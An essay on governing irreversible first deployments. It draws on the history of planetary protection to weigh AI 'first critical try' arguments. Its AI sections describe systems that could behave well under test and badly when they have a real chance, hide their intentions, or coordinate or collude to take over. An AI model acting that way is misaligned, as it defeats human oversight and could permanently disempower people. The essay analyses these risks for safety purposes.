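# Governing irreversible first deployments: what planetary protection shows and what it implies for AI

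## What planetary protection is and why it cannot rely on trial and error

Planetary protection is the practice of keeping Earth's microbes off other worlds and keeping any organisms that may live on those worlds off Earth. Space agencies have worked on this since the late 1950s by sterilising spacecraft, setting limits on the chance of contamination and quarantining whatever comes back. They have had to write the rules without learning from accidents, because by the time they discovered that a weak rule had let a planet be contaminated, it would be too late to undo the contamination.

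Most technologies become safe through iteration. People use them, some of them fail, engineers find out why, and the next version is better. After an air crash, investigators recover the wreckage and trace the fault, and the manufacturer changes the part in every aircraft still flying. Learning this way depends on two conditions that nearly always hold. Someone must survive the failure with the means to correct it, and someone must notice the failure before it has gone too far. People noticed the harm from asbestos late because the cancers it causes can take decades to appear, and in the meantime builders had put it into a great many homes and schools. People can still remove it, although the work is slow and expensive.

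A one-try deployment is a first use in which a serious failure would be irreversible and leave no chance to correct the design and try again. The scientists who founded planetary protection feared that both the outbound and return legs of a flight to another planet might be one-try deployments.

### Forward and back contamination

Forward contamination means carrying Earth organisms or organic material to another world. One harm is that it could ruin the search for life there. Suppose a few bacteria ride to Mars on a lander, reach a damp pocket below the surface and multiply. Thirty years later, another mission drills nearby and finds living cells. *When Biospheres Collide* (Meltzer, 2011), a history of NASA's planetary protection programmes, describes how the founders dreaded finding organisms without being able to tell whether they were native or had arrived on the spacecraft sent to look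 for them.

A genetic test might not show whether a microbe found on Mars was native or had arrived on a lander. Impacts have moved a good deal of rock between Mars and Earth, so native Martian life could be distantly related to ours and share its chemistry. Cassie Conley, then NASA's planetary protection officer, writes in the foreword to Meltzer's book that she had an experiment with small animals aboard the Space Shuttle Columbia when it broke up on re-entry in 2003, and that many of the animals survived. If shielded animals can live through such a fall, microbes inside a meteorite plausibly can too, so familiar DNA would not prove that a cell had come from the lander. Sequencing could identify a species already known from the clean room where engineers built the lander, but it would help less with a species that nobody had catalogued.

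We may notice contamination of another planet even later than we noticed the harm from asbestos. A lander that contaminates a planet can still send back its pictures and finish its mission, so it would look successful by every measure the engineers watch. The first sign of contamination could look like the discovery of alien life. No one knows how to sterilise the ground beneath a planet's surface once something is growing in it.

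The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), the international scientific body that maintains the planetary protection policy, considers it extremely unlikely that Earth microbes would multiply on another body in the solar system. Most places a spacecraft can reach appear hostile to all known life, though COSPAR (2026) notes that microbes might be able to grow in some pockets. Care is still warranted because the damage would be permanent and is hard to rule out.

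Planetary protection also rests on a view of what is worth protecting. Perry Stabekis, a contractor who served under every NASA planetary protection officer up to the time of Meltzer's book, told Meltzer that the policy has no ethical component and preserves planets for biological study, not for their own sake. The astronomer Carl Sagan argued in 1980 that if Mars has life, people should leave the planet alone, even if the Martians are only microbes. Robert Zubrin and Richard Wagner disagree, arguing that Martian microbes would deserve no more consideration than the ones people kill on Earth every day. COSPAR's objectives are closer to the policy Stabekis described. They require that missions not compromise the study of how life and its chemistry began, and that they not endanger the Earth. On that view, a failure to prevent forward contamination deprives humanity of knowledge, perhaps irreplaceable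 knowledge, but does not take lives.

Back contamination, which means bringing possibly harmful extraterrestrial material to Earth, could do far more harm. Suppose a capsule of Martian soil cracks open on landing and an organism inside it escapes and spreads. It could do damage without infecting anyone, by displacing microbes on which other living things depend. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg, who did more than anyone to raise the alarm, explained the worry to a reporter for Time's *Danger from Space* with the case of South Pacific islanders, whom measles and whooping cough almost wiped out in the nineteenth century. The comparison fits only loosely, because measles had long since adapted to human bodies and a Martian microbe would never have encountered one. That makes infection less likely but does little to rule out ecological damage. John Rummel, another former holder of Conley's post,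 concedes in the preface to Meltzer's history that there are no data on how Earth's life and an alien organism would interact. An experiment to collect such data would have to use the biosphere people live in, because no other is available.

### The warnings of 1957 and 1958

In December 1957, two months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, Lederberg set out the problem in a one-page memorandum, *Lunar Biology?* (Lederberg, 1957). He pointed out that a rocket could soon crash on the Moon and scatter bacterial spores there, but that it would probably be many more years before anyone could bring back a sample. By then it might be impossible to test panspermia, the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius's idea that spores can drift naturally between worlds. Lederberg asked for an expert committee to advise governments.

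The following June, Lederberg and the biophysicist Dean Cowie made the same point more generally in *Moondust*, published in the journal *Science* (Lederberg and Cowie, 1958). In their view, the ability to spoil an investigation had arrived well before the ability to carry it out. This meant that for some years every mistake would go unseen, because the instruments that could detect it did not yet exist, and that waiting for evidence of harm would mean waiting until the harm was complete.

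Lederberg also wrote to the US National Academy of Sciences. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Launching a New Science*, the letters were partly motivated by a political fear that military rivalry would drive the space programme without regard for the science. The Academy's council responded on 8 February 1958 with a resolution, preserved in the National Academy of Sciences' *Addendum to Minutes of the Meeting of the Council* (1958). It urged scientists to plan carefully so that first missions would not "make impossible forever after critical scientific experiments". The council then asked the International Council of Scientific Unions, the umbrella body for the world's scientific societies, to take the matter up. Lederberg later recalled that the Academy's president, Detlev Bronk, chose this route so that nobody would have to persuade the rest of the world to accept an American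 proposal.

The result was a temporary committee, the Committee on Contamination by Extraterrestrial Exploration (CETEX), which met in The Hague on 12 and 13 May 1958. Its draft conclusions survive in a letter to Lederberg from its rapporteur, Alexander (1958). The committee thought some Earth organisms might well grow on Mars, since water, nitrogen, carbon oxides and sunlight all seemed to be present. It concluded that no vehicle should land there, by design or by accident, unless its builders had taken every precaution to keep living things off it.

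The committee partly disagreed with Lederberg about the Moon. It judged that sunlight would long ago have destroyed any drifting spores, leaving no panspermia test to spoil, and that nothing from Earth could grow there without water. But it raised the possibility that slow chemistry on the way to life was going on in the lunar dust, and that large molecules from Earth might act as templates and distort it. A dead bacterium would do as much harm in this way as a live one, so sterilising the rocket would not help. The committee proposed confining landings to limited areas to keep any damage local.

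Within six months of the first memorandum, well-informed people disagreed about which opportunities a careless mission would destroy. Later evidence has ruled out most of the Moon as a place where such opportunities could be lost. NASA now regards the period for keeping the Moon biologically clean as over (Benardini, Lalime and Spry, 2026, *Office of Planetary Protection Update*). It asks lunar lander missions only to record the gases their engines release and, near the poles, the organic materials they carry. Agencies can relax a strict rule when the facts allow it, but tightening a lax rule does not undo contamination that has already happened.

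### The committee, the agency and the treaty

NASA, the American space agency, began operating on 1 October 1958. The International Council of Scientific Unions created COSPAR at a meeting that began the next day, and COSPAR took over the work of CETEX in 1959. COSPAR's members are national scientific bodies and international scientific unions. Its Panel on Planetary Protection drafts its planetary protection policy. According to COSPAR, about half the panel's members represent the national or international authorities responsible for compliance with space law. The policy is a voluntary standard that COSPAR has no power to enforce.

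According to Conley, the job of NASA's planetary protection officer is to ensure that missions contaminate neither the worlds they visit nor the Earth when they return. NASA (2021) placed the current officer, Nick Benardini, in its safety office, which is separate from the directorate that runs its science missions.

The binding law is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Article IX requires states to explore in a way that avoids "harmful contamination" of celestial bodies and adverse changes to the Earth's environment from extraterrestrial matter, and to adopt "appropriate measures" for this where necessary. States must also act with due regard for each other's interests, and consult other states before any activity that they have reason to believe could seriously interfere with another state's peaceful use of space. Article VI makes each state responsible for everything its nationals do in space,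 so a government must authorise a private company's Mars lander and continue to supervise it during the flight.

The treaty does not define harmful contamination. Meltzer notes that the phrase could cover damage to a planet's ecology or only damage to scientific work, and COSPAR's policy has in practice filled the gap. According to the National Academies' *Review and Assessment of Planetary Protection Policy Development Processes* (2018), states had followed COSPAR's guidance for five decades without a serious dispute over what Article IX means. The reviewers explained that few countries flew missions that raised the issue, the United States led both in space and in COSPAR, and no private company had yet tried to reach Mars. The system achieved this good record under fairly easy conditions.

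NASA adopted a policy of sterilising its probes as far as feasible in 1959, and COSPAR set its first limits on the probability of carrying living organisms to a planet in 1964. NASA quarantined the Apollo 11 crew in 1969 and, according to Nautilus' *How the Cold War Created Astrobiology* (2014), ended the practice after Apollo 14, once the lunar surface had proved effectively sterile. Two Viking landers looked for microbes in Martian soil in 1976. In 1984 COSPAR replaced its numerical criterion with categories based on the target and the type of mission, and in 2008 it added guidelines for sending people to Mars. New rules for icy moons and similar bodies appeared in January 2026. In September the COSPAR panel endorsed a return to numerical criteria as a second way for Mars missions to comply, based on a modelled probability of contamination, and left the final decision to COSPAR's Bureau,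 as Cowing (2026) reported in *COSPAR Panel On Planetary Protection Endorses Proposed Update*. NASA's Administrator, Jared Isaacman, ordered a similar change, with recommendations due in December 2026, in a directive that Cowing (2026) reprinted in *Planetary Protection Directive From NASA Administrator Isaacman*. In October a NASA team with outside members met in Cleveland to reassess the rules for Mars, according to Cowing (2026) in *M-FORCE Tiger Team Meets To Modernize Planetary Protection*.

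### What deployment means for a spacecraft and for an AI model

For a spacecraft, deployment is the launch. Until then, engineers can swab it, bake it and take it apart. After launch, controllers can still steer the spacecraft but can no longer clean it. A mission that brings samples to Earth has a second irreversible step later, when controllers can no longer divert its capsule from entering the atmosphere.

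An AI model is a program that a developer produces by training it on large amounts of data instead of writing it rule by rule. It is harder to say when a model is deployed, because the developer's own staff may have used it for months before customers can, which is called internal deployment. Usually the developer runs the model on its own servers and lets customers send it requests, so it can restrict or withdraw the model at short notice. It may instead publish the model's parameters, the numbers produced by training, so that anyone can copy and run the model. This is called an open-weight release, and nobody can recall it once others have copied the parameters.

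Until now, developers have mostly made AI safer by iteration. When a chatbot invents a court case and a lawyer cites it, for example, a judge objects and the developer trains the next version to do it less. People who worry about advanced AI doubt that the two conditions will continue to hold. A sufficiently capable system might do harm that leaves nobody able to correct it. It might also behave well whenever it was being tested and badly only when it had a real opportunity to do harm, so developers would discover the problem too late to fix it. Some of these people refer to a "first critical try", the first time an AI system, or a group of them, could permanently disempower humanity if it tried. Others dispute that there will be any such moment.

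AI developers have one advantage over the planners of 1958. They release new models every few months and watch millions of people use them, so they see many failures, nearly all of them survivable. But nobody has yet shown how much of what they learn from systems that could not have done permanent harm will apply to the first system that can.

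## Deciding whether a deployment allows only one try

People can get this judgement wrong in two ways. If engineers treat an ordinary product as though its first failure would be final, they give up iteration, the cheapest way of making it safe. If they treat a one-try deployment as an ordinary product, they discover the mistake when it is too late to matter. Four questions help to tell the cases apart:

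1. Could the failure be permanent?
2. Would anyone notice it while there was still time to act?
3. Would the means of correcting it survive the failure?
4. Do safer trials resemble the real deployment closely enough to expose the failure beforehand?

A deployment allows more than one try if people can undo a failure, or if the failure develops slowly enough for someone to catch it and the tools for stopping it still work. Otherwise it allows only one. Good trials can make that one try likely to succeed, but they do not make a second one possible.

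The four questions pick out decisions in which even a small probability of failure deserves attention, but someone still has to estimate that probability. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, points out that a sip from a new bottle of water allows only one try if the water might contain a deadly poison. Nobody worries about this, because bottled water is almost never poisoned.

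### Would contaminating Mars be permanent?

On the strictest view of Mars, a few living microbes in the wrong place could contaminate the planet irreversibly. In December 1999 NASA's Mars Polar Lander crashed into ice-rich ground near the south pole. Because it carried no instruments for detecting life, NASA had cleaned it to a looser standard than it would have required of a lander that did, and pieces carrying living microbes may be lodged in the ice. The tilt of the planet's axis changes over a cycle of roughly 100,000 years. According to the National Research Council's *Preventing the Forward Contamination of Mars* (2006), climate models suggest that when the tilt is greatest, summer temperatures near the poles could stay above the melting point of water for months each year, for perhaps thousands of years. Microbes that had stayed dormant until then might start to grow. The council's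 committee did not know whether any could survive that long. A few members wanted an immediate review of the rules for every mission in development, while others wanted no action without more data.

In *The overprotection of Mars* (2013), the astrobiologists Fairén and Schulze-Makuch argued that agencies' heavy spending on sterilisation was holding back the search for life. In *The overprotection of Mars?* (2013), a news report on the debate, Fairén argued that spacecraft don't need cleaning if Earth life cannot thrive on Mars, and that if it can, it is probably there already, carried by meteorites over four billion years or by imperfectly cleaned landers over four decades. Conley and Rummel, the two NASA planetary protection officers quoted earlier, published a rebuttal, and the two sides were still arguing five years later.

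Good evidence suggests that Earth life would struggle on the surface of Mars. Sunlight there kills exposed bacteria within minutes. Fairén, Parro and colleagues (2017), in *Searching for Life on Mars Before It Is Too Late*, found no convincing demonstration that an Earth microbe could reproduce and form a community on the Martian surface. The closest result was a Siberian bacterium that grew in cold, thin, oxygen-free air, but it grew on a rich broth that Martian soil does not contain. The upper Dry Valleys of Antarctica are much milder than Mars, and the wind constantly brings in new microbes, yet the soil supports very little microbial activity.

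Living spores would also be hard to find again. *Dispersal of Bacterial Spores Away From Spacecraft on the Martian Surface* (Cowing, 2026) reports on a model in which a landing throws 100 spores into the air and none of them dies. With no wind, the chance of picking one up in a later sample of two square centimetres is at most about 1 in 1,000 within 10 metres of the landing point. In a light wind, it is 1 in 100,000 at 20 metres and 1 in 20 million at 500 metres. This suggests that stray spores are unlikely to cause false alarms, but the model did not cover what would happen if a spore landed somewhere it could grow.

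Rummel and Conley (2015), in *Protecting the Planets from Biological Contamination*, noted that Martian dust can settle on a spacecraft and shield microbes from ultraviolet light. *Enhancing Mars Life Explorer (MLE) with True Agnostic Life Detection Capabilities* (2025), a critique of a proposed life-seeking lander, adds that some organisms might survive long enough to travel hundreds of miles to a more hospitable spot. The National Academies' *Review of the MEPAG Report on Mars Special Regions* (2015) observes that large-scale growth would require chemical energy as well as water and warmth, and that species which depend on one another would all have to survive the journey. Earth life therefore seems unlikely to take over the planet, but a small colony in one damp pocket is more plausible and could be enough to spoil the search for life there.

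So whether contamination is permanent depends on where it happens. A later expedition could collect wreckage from the open surface and turn over the soil so that sunlight would sterilise it. It could not do this in a cave or in underground water that a dirty drill had reached.

### Meteorites and uncleaned landers

Roughly 500 meteorites heavier than half a kilogram fall on Earth each year. The National Academies' *Assessment of Planetary Protection Requirements for Mars Sample Return Missions* roughly estimates that perhaps five of them come from Mars. The Martian meteorites in collections spent between 350,000 and 16 million years in space, but Davis, Horner and colleagues (2026) simulated the journey in *Could life have been transferred from Mars to Earth?* and found that some rocks could arrive within a few years.

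Those rocks travel from Mars to Earth, but Fairén's dilemma depends on Earth microbes having reached Mars. Rummel and Conley cite an estimate that rocks go from Earth to Mars about a tenth as often. Exchange in both directions was much more common when the solar system was young, and nobody has established that anything alive ever survived the trip either way. If ancient Earth life did settle on Mars, it has probably been evolving separately for billions of years and would be a remarkable discovery. Microbes newly carried there by a lander would still interfere with studying it.

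The National Academies considered the same argument for samples brought to Earth and rejected it. Martian meteorites have done no known harm in modern times, but nobody can rule out that they did in the distant past. A sample would also spend less than a year in space, inside a protective container, so any organisms in it would be more likely to arrive alive than those in a meteorite. The critics accept this conclusion. *Is Searching for Martian Life a Priority for the Mars Community?* (Fairén, Parro and colleagues, 2018) argues for looser rules for outbound spacecraft but would keep the rules against back contamination.

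The argument from uncleaned landers is partly right. According to Fairén and colleagues, even the cleanest missions carried hundreds of thousands of microbes. The Curiosity rover has nonetheless had trouble finding any organic compounds. This is fair evidence that contamination has not spread across the planet, but weak evidence about Special Regions, the places on Mars where Earth organisms might be able to multiply, because the rules have kept most landers away from them. No mission has gone back to an old landing site to look for surviving microbes, either.

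The answers to the remaining questions count more clearly against the critics. The first question is whether anyone would notice contamination. Fairén and colleagues think modern genetics could identify a microbe carried from Earth, much as microbiologists traced a disease of Italian olive trees in 2013 to a bacterial strain from Costa Rica. Rummel and Conley replied that Martian life might not use DNA and that, if it did, it might exchange genes with microbes from Earth. These replies are better read as covering two possibilities, since nobody knows which kind of life Mars would have, though Fairén and colleagues call them contradictory. In both cases someone would first have to drill in the right place with the right instruments, perhaps decades too late.

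People on Earth would survive the contamination of Mars but could not clean it up underground. Laboratory experiments are only a rough guide to what would happen there. Fairén and colleagues quote a review led by Rummel, which says that most experiments simulating Mars apply one condition at a time, or at most two or three together. They use this to show that nobody has demonstrated growth under real Martian conditions, but it also means that nobody has ruled it out.

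On this evidence, landing on dry, open ground looks much less like a one-try deployment than drilling into a wet place. In 2021 a committee moved the advice in this direction, and the National Academies' *Report Identifies New Approach for Some NASA Missions to Prevent Contaminating Mars* describes criteria that could allow lighter cleaning requirements at some sites.

### The dispute over a first critical try in AI

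Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has argued for years that humanity will get only one real attempt at superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), he supports this with three historical failures, two of them involving spacecraft.

A means of correction is useful only if it survives the error. The Viking 1 Mars lander's builders expected something to go wrong, so they designed it to accept new software by radio, but this means of correction was part of the machine it was supposed to correct. After six years on Mars, the lander's battery began to weaken, and on 11 November 1982 controllers sent an update to manage it better. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive the command that would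 have repaired it. Engineers tried for several months to regain contact before giving up, according to *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded*, an announcement from JPL, the laboratory that ran the mission.

NASA lost Mars Observer in August 1993, after eleven months of flight and three days before it was due to enter orbit. Contact ended when the spacecraft pressurised its fuel tanks, before the engine restart during which Yudkowsky writes that it exploded. JPL's *Potential Causes of the Loss of Mars Observer Identified* explains that the spacecraft had switched off its transmitter to protect it from the shock, so the failure left no data. Investigators thought the most likely cause was that oxidiser had leaked past some valves during the cruise and met the fuel in the pipes. AIP's *Final Report Issued on Mars Observer Loss* says the valves were meant to work for five days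 near Earth. The investigators criticised the project for relying too much on hardware and procedures inherited from different missions. The engineers knew the physics and had flown many spacecraft, but their experience did not cover eleven months in the cold.

The third case is the Maginot Line, the fortifications France built after the First World War. French planners had learned the lessons of that war and expected any attack through the Ardennes forest to be slow enough for reinforcements to arrive. In 1940 the German army came through faster than that, and France fell before it could apply what it learned from the attack. France could survive losing some of the many battles it fought, but it could not fight the war again.

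Yudkowsky thinks AI is worse than any of these, because the conditions that make a test safe also make it unlike the real deployment. Developers can only experiment on systems that would not kill everyone if the experiment went wrong. Such a system, if it reasons correctly, will conclude that it could not win a fight with humanity. Its good behaviour is then weak evidence of how a system that could win would behave, just as lending someone ten dollars will not show whether they can be trusted with a billion.

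Examples chosen because they failed cannot show how often first attempts fail. Carlsmith cites the Moon landing as something complicated that people got right the first time, by first doing less dangerous trials that were similar enough to teach them what they needed. Carlsmith therefore separates the claim that there will be a first critical try from the claim that people cannot learn enough beforehand to succeed at it. People often treat these claims as one, but the first could be true even if the second is false.

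Carlsmith defines the first critical try through the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, which is roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans by trying to. AI systems could have such an advantage in four ways:

| Kind of advantage | What would disempower humanity | Prospects for preventing it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One system acts alone | Keep the rest of the world strong compared with any single system |
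| Coordination | Several systems act together | Rely less on AI systems to restrain each other, and close the channels they could use to coordinate |
| Short-term correlation | Many systems seek power within a short period, without coordinating | Hardest to prevent, since closing those channels is not enough |
| Long-term correlation | Many systems seek power over a long period, without coordinating | Easier, since people have time to correct each attempt before the next |

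Preventing one kind of critical try can create another. The best defence against a very capable AI hacker may be other AI systems that guard computer networks, but the hacker and the guards might then be able to take over together. AI systems could also act at the same time without communicating. A war, for example, could make seizing power more attractive to many of them at once. If the attempts came months apart, however, people might contain the first and learn from it, as in ordinary iteration. Carlsmith also warns that people might not know when a critical try was happening, and that surviving one would not rule out others.

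### How far lessons transfer

In his 2022 essay *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied to an earlier version of Yudkowsky's argument. Christiano agrees that the first critical try has to succeed but expects researchers to learn a lot from experiments and failures before it. For instance, they can build small models of the failures they fear and see which remedies work. Sam Marks, another AI safety researcher, took a similar position in the discussion below Yudkowsky's 2026 essay. Marks accepts that each new level of capability carries some risk of an unrecoverable catastrophe but thinks work with weaker systems can reduce that risk substantially. Researchers could use those systems to study misbehaviour, strengthen the world's defences and help with alignment research.

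Much of that discussion was about whether critics had misrepresented Yudkowsky, who does not claim that people can learn nothing from safe trials. Mars Observer failed, but it would have failed sooner if NASA had never flown a spacecraft before. People must have learned enough before they face the dangerous case, and several commenters concluded that the real disagreement is over how much of what they learn from safe trials will transfer to it. One of them pointed out that analogies with spacecraft and forts cannot settle that for AI.

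Evidence from the leading developers could change the estimate. One commenter asked whether their safety researchers find that they learn a great deal from one model to the next. If the researchers could usually predict correctly, before training a new model, how it would misbehave, that would be evidence that lessons transfer. Marks lists other relevant factors, including how long people have to work with the weaker systems and how closely those systems resemble the stronger ones.

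However, all such evidence comes from steps between systems that could not have taken over. An AI system might behave differently in a test because it is being watched, whereas the valves on Mars Observer behaved differently in testing and in flight for other reasons. This is the best reason for thinking that transfer will be worse for AI than for spacecraft. Researchers can study this in weaker systems by checking whether they act differently when they believe they are being tested. If they do, a good test record is weaker evidence of how they will behave in use. A later system might still act differently even if the weaker ones do not.

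### When it pays to wait

People who cannot tell whether a deployment allows only one try may be able to delay it and find out more. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that delaying an irreversible action can have considerable value even for someone who is not averse to risk, because it lets them use what they learn in the meantime. A calculation that leaves out this value will favour irreversible actions too often.

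Suppose deploying now would gain 100 but carry a 0.4% chance of losing 20,000. The expected loss is 0.004 × 20,000 = 80, so deploying now is worth 20. Suppose waiting would cut the gain to 90 but reveal beforehand whether the danger was real. In 99.6% of cases there is no danger and the deployment gains 90. In the rest, people cancel it and gain nothing. Waiting is therefore worth 0.996 × 90, or about 89.6, more than four times as much as deploying now.

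Suppose instead that the damage is repairable and the loss is 1,000. The expected loss falls to 4, acting now is worth 96, and waiting is a mistake. The two choices are about equal when the loss is 2,600. When a failure is repairable, people also learn about the danger by going ahead, which is why iteration works so well for most technologies.

Waiting is better because of what people can learn during the delay. If they learned nothing and went ahead anyway, they would get 90 minus the same expected loss of 80, which is worse than starting at once. But the information does not have to be very reliable. With these numbers, waiting does as well as acting now if it has about a one in eight chance of revealing a real danger.

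On Mars, agencies may not be able to wait indefinitely. Fairén and colleagues argue that agencies should send robots into Special Regions soon, because astronauts will bring microbes that nobody can remove. *A Framework for Evaluating Forward Contamination Risk for Bio-ISRU Microorganisms* (2026) likewise treats the arrival of Earth organisms with crewed missions as inevitable. If people land in the 2040s, as several agencies and companies hope, there may be no time for a second robotic mission after an unclear result from the first. Rummel replies that engineers already know how to clean a robot well enough, as they did for Viking, so agencies can explore these regions without sending a dirty one. Fairén answers that Viking spent over a tenth of its one billion dollars on planetary protection, and that such costs have helped to prevent any comparable mission since. Both sides want to explore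 before astronauts arrive, but they disagree about how much contamination to risk in doing so.

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made a broader objection to caution in *Searching for Safety* (1988). A rule that forbids any trial not yet shown to be safe also prevents people from discovering safer methods. Patients die waiting for a drug that would have saved them, and nobody counts them as casualties of the delay. Wildavsky thought that when dangers are poorly understood, societies usually do better to build their ability to recover than to try to prevent every harm. The example above can include the losses from delay. If waiting cut the gain from 100 to less than about 20, acting now would be the better choice. The advice to rely on recovery is harder to apply to a one-try deployment, because recovery requires survivors who still have the means to recover.

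In *Averting Catastrophe* (1986), Joseph Morone and Edward Woodhouse studied how American regulators had dealt with hazards such as toxic chemicals, nuclear power and genetic engineering. They proposed a middle course for technologies whose errors would be intolerable, where ordinary trial and error is too dangerous and certainty is out of reach. They advised regulators to first limit the worst that could happen, by containing the technology or restricting its use, and to set the initial rules more strictly than the evidence seems to require. Regulators should then test the most worrying uncertainties deliberately instead of waiting for an accident, and relax the rules as results come in.

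Biologists did much of this with recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms. They paused some experiments in 1974. Two years later the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines that banned the most worrying work and required physical containment or weakened bacteria for much of the rest. The NIH loosened the guidelines over the following years as the feared hazards did not appear. This approach replaces one large trial with several smaller ones whose failures people can survive. It works only if the small trials provide information about the large one, so the argument about transfer still applies.

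### Three AI deployments

**An update to a chatbot.** A bad update can permanently harm a person who follows dangerous advice, but the developer can still correct the model. Users complain quickly, and the developer can restore the previous version within hours. It can also try the update on a small share of users first, in conditions very like those of the full release. Iteration suits this case, and Wildavsky's warning about the harm done by delay applies in full. But the answer depends on the particular model and its use, so an update that made the same chatbot much better at breaking into computer systems would need a fresh assessment.

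After **an open-weight release**, nobody can recall the parameters, but that does not make every failure irreversible. A small translation model might make embarrassing mistakes for ever without doing serious damage. A model that could help someone make a dangerous virus could do serious damage, and its developer would not see people using it on their own machines. Governments and companies could still respond, for example by screening DNA orders, but the model would remain available. The developer can make trials fairly realistic by trying to strip out the model's safeguards, as outsiders will, though it cannot test techniques that nobody has invented yet. It can also run the model on its own servers for some months first, which delays the release but keeps open the choice to cancel it.

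**A system able to take over.** A takeover by an AI system would be permanent by definition, since the people who might have corrected the system would have lost the power to do so. The system would have reason to hide its intentions until it was too late to stop it. Many of the tools people would use against it would probably be AI systems too, which would put them in the position of the Viking controllers, who could make repairs only through the machine that had failed. Nobody can safely test such a system by giving it a real opportunity to take over, and a fake opportunity is informative only if the system cannot tell that it is fake.

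The best way to improve the answers to these four questions is to act before the system exists. Carlsmith recommends trying to ensure that no single AI system is ever in a position to take over, so that people's safety does not depend on its choosing not to. People would also have to ask the questions early, because a system its developer uses internally could reach that position before public release, and a review that begins at release might come too late.

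## Setting the acceptable probability and the period it covers

Anyone making a one-try deployment has to decide how much risk to accept. Space agencies have done this by setting a probability limit, the highest acceptable chance of the unwanted event. A figure such as one in 10,000 means little until people know which event it refers to, whether it covers one mission or a whole programme, and how many years it covers. Since 1964 the rules have applied such a figure to at least five different events, and the same figure can be a hundred times stricter for one event than for another.

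### From a goal for Mars to a limit for each spacecraft

Carl Sagan and the physicist Sidney Coleman imagined a programme of 1,200 biological experiments on Mars and asked for a 0.999 probability of finishing it before Earth organisms contaminated the planet. They worked backwards from the remaining one in 1,000 chance of contamination over the whole programme to find how clean each spacecraft had to be. They published the analysis in 1965, but COSPAR's experts had already used it at a meeting in Florence in May 1964.

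The 0.999 was a choice, which Sagan, Levinthal and Lederberg (1967), in *Contamination of Mars*, described as a measure of commitment to the search for life. They supposed that this commitment might be uncertain by a factor of 100. Levinthal, Lederberg and Sagan (1968), in *Relationship of Planetary Quarantine to Biological Search Strategy*, wrote that the standard assumed that detecting and describing life mattered more than anything else about Mars, and that the search might need as many as 60 missions. Nobody had carefully analysed what else people might want Mars for. If they someday tried to make it habitable, for instance, dormant spores from Earth might revive and outcompete the plants they brought.

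*A Critique of Current Spacecraft Sterilization Standards*, based on comments to a NASA subcommittee in December 1965, sets out the rest of the calculation:

1. Sagan and Coleman split the one in 1,000 equally between landers and spacecraft that would only fly past or orbit Mars. Each group got one in 2,000.
2. They assumed 30 flybys and orbiters and counted any crash as contamination. Dividing one in 2,000 by 30 gives each of them about a one in 60,000 chance of hitting Mars by accident.
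3. For landers, they put the chance that a released organism would grow and spread at one in 100. If 60 landers flew, each could have a one in 1,200 chance of releasing an organism, because 60 × 1/1,200 × 1/100 is one in 2,000.

Sagan and Coleman themselves got different results, about one in 25,000 for a flyby or orbiter and one in 5,000 for a lander. According to the critique, they had used logarithms to the wrong base, which more than doubled both allowances. Even so, the lander allowance was much stricter than 60 landers would require, because the formula counted only successful experiments and gave most experiments a poor chance of success. Completing 1,200 experiments successfully would have taken hundreds of landers.

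The Florence group had nine members from six countries. Sagan and his co-authors recalled that everyone present gave a best estimate for each quantity in the formula, and the group discussed the estimates until it settled on a value. Its report to COSPAR proposed two limits. The chance that a single living organism was aboard a lander had to be below one in 10,000. The chance that an unsterilised flyby or orbiter would hit the planet by accident had to be below three in 100,000 until the end of the first period of exploration by landers, which the group expected to last about a decade. COSPAR adopted both figures that year.

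The group set the limit on a single organism because one might be enough to contaminate the planet. It calculated that an organism dividing once every 30 days would, if none of its descendants died, match the bacterial population of the Earth in eight years. It also counted organisms aboard the lander instead of those released, since nobody knew how many would escape from the hardware over several decades. The members called the scientific desirability of sterility "absolute" but accepted that the degree of sterility required had to rest on a judgement about risk, or exploration would become impossibly difficult.

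The critique calculated that these limits implied 555 lander launches in about a decade. It found that with a more realistic 30 landers, a chance of roughly two in 1,000 that a lander carried an organism would have met the same goal. It did not recommend relaxing the limit on those grounds alone. By 1969 the international limit on that chance was one in 1,000, according to Steg and Cornell's *Biological Losses and the Quarantine Policy for Mars*, close to what an estimate of 60 landers would have justified originally.

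Others wanted COSPAR to drop the limits. In 1967 the biologist Norman Horowitz and two colleagues argued that organisms sealed inside a spacecraft had almost no chance of getting out, and that any that did would almost certainly fail to multiply. Sagan and colleagues replied that the relevant probabilities were uncertain by factors of 100 or more, and that the burden of proof should fall on whoever wanted weaker standards. They refused to treat a one-in-100 risk as zero when so much was at stake.

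### Dividing the total among missions and countries

In 1969 COSPAR agreed that the chance of contaminating a planet should be no more than one in 1,000 during the period of biological exploration. This is the period when people try to keep a world uncontaminated so that they can search it for life. The limit covered all countries together, and according to the National Academies' *Policies and Practices in Planetary Protection*, each country then received a fraction of it. Hall, in *Planetary Quarantine*, dates the one-in-1,000 figure to 1964.

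If each mission has a chance q of contaminating the planet, it leaves the planet clean with probability 1 − q. If the missions are independent, n of them all leave it clean with probability (1 − q)^n. The chance that at least one contaminates it is therefore

1 − (1 − q)^n

which is close to n × q when the total is small.

| Chance per mission | Number of missions | Chance of contamination overall |
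|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 1.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50 | 4.9% |
| 1 in 50,000 | 50 | 0.1% |

Planners who start from a total probability use the same formula in reverse. To keep the total within one in 1,000 over 50 missions, they can allow each mission a chance of about one in 50,000. Schalkowsky, Hall and Kline (1969), in *Potential Effects of Recent Findings on Spacecraft Sterilization Requirements*, assumed 100 flights and so arrived at one in 100,000 for each.

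NASA allowed different missions different probabilities of contaminating Mars. Hall lists limits of 4.5 in 100,000 for Mariner 4, which flew past Mars in 1965, and one in 10,000 for each of the two Viking launches. The two Vikings together were therefore allowed a fifth of the total probability set for all countries' missions.

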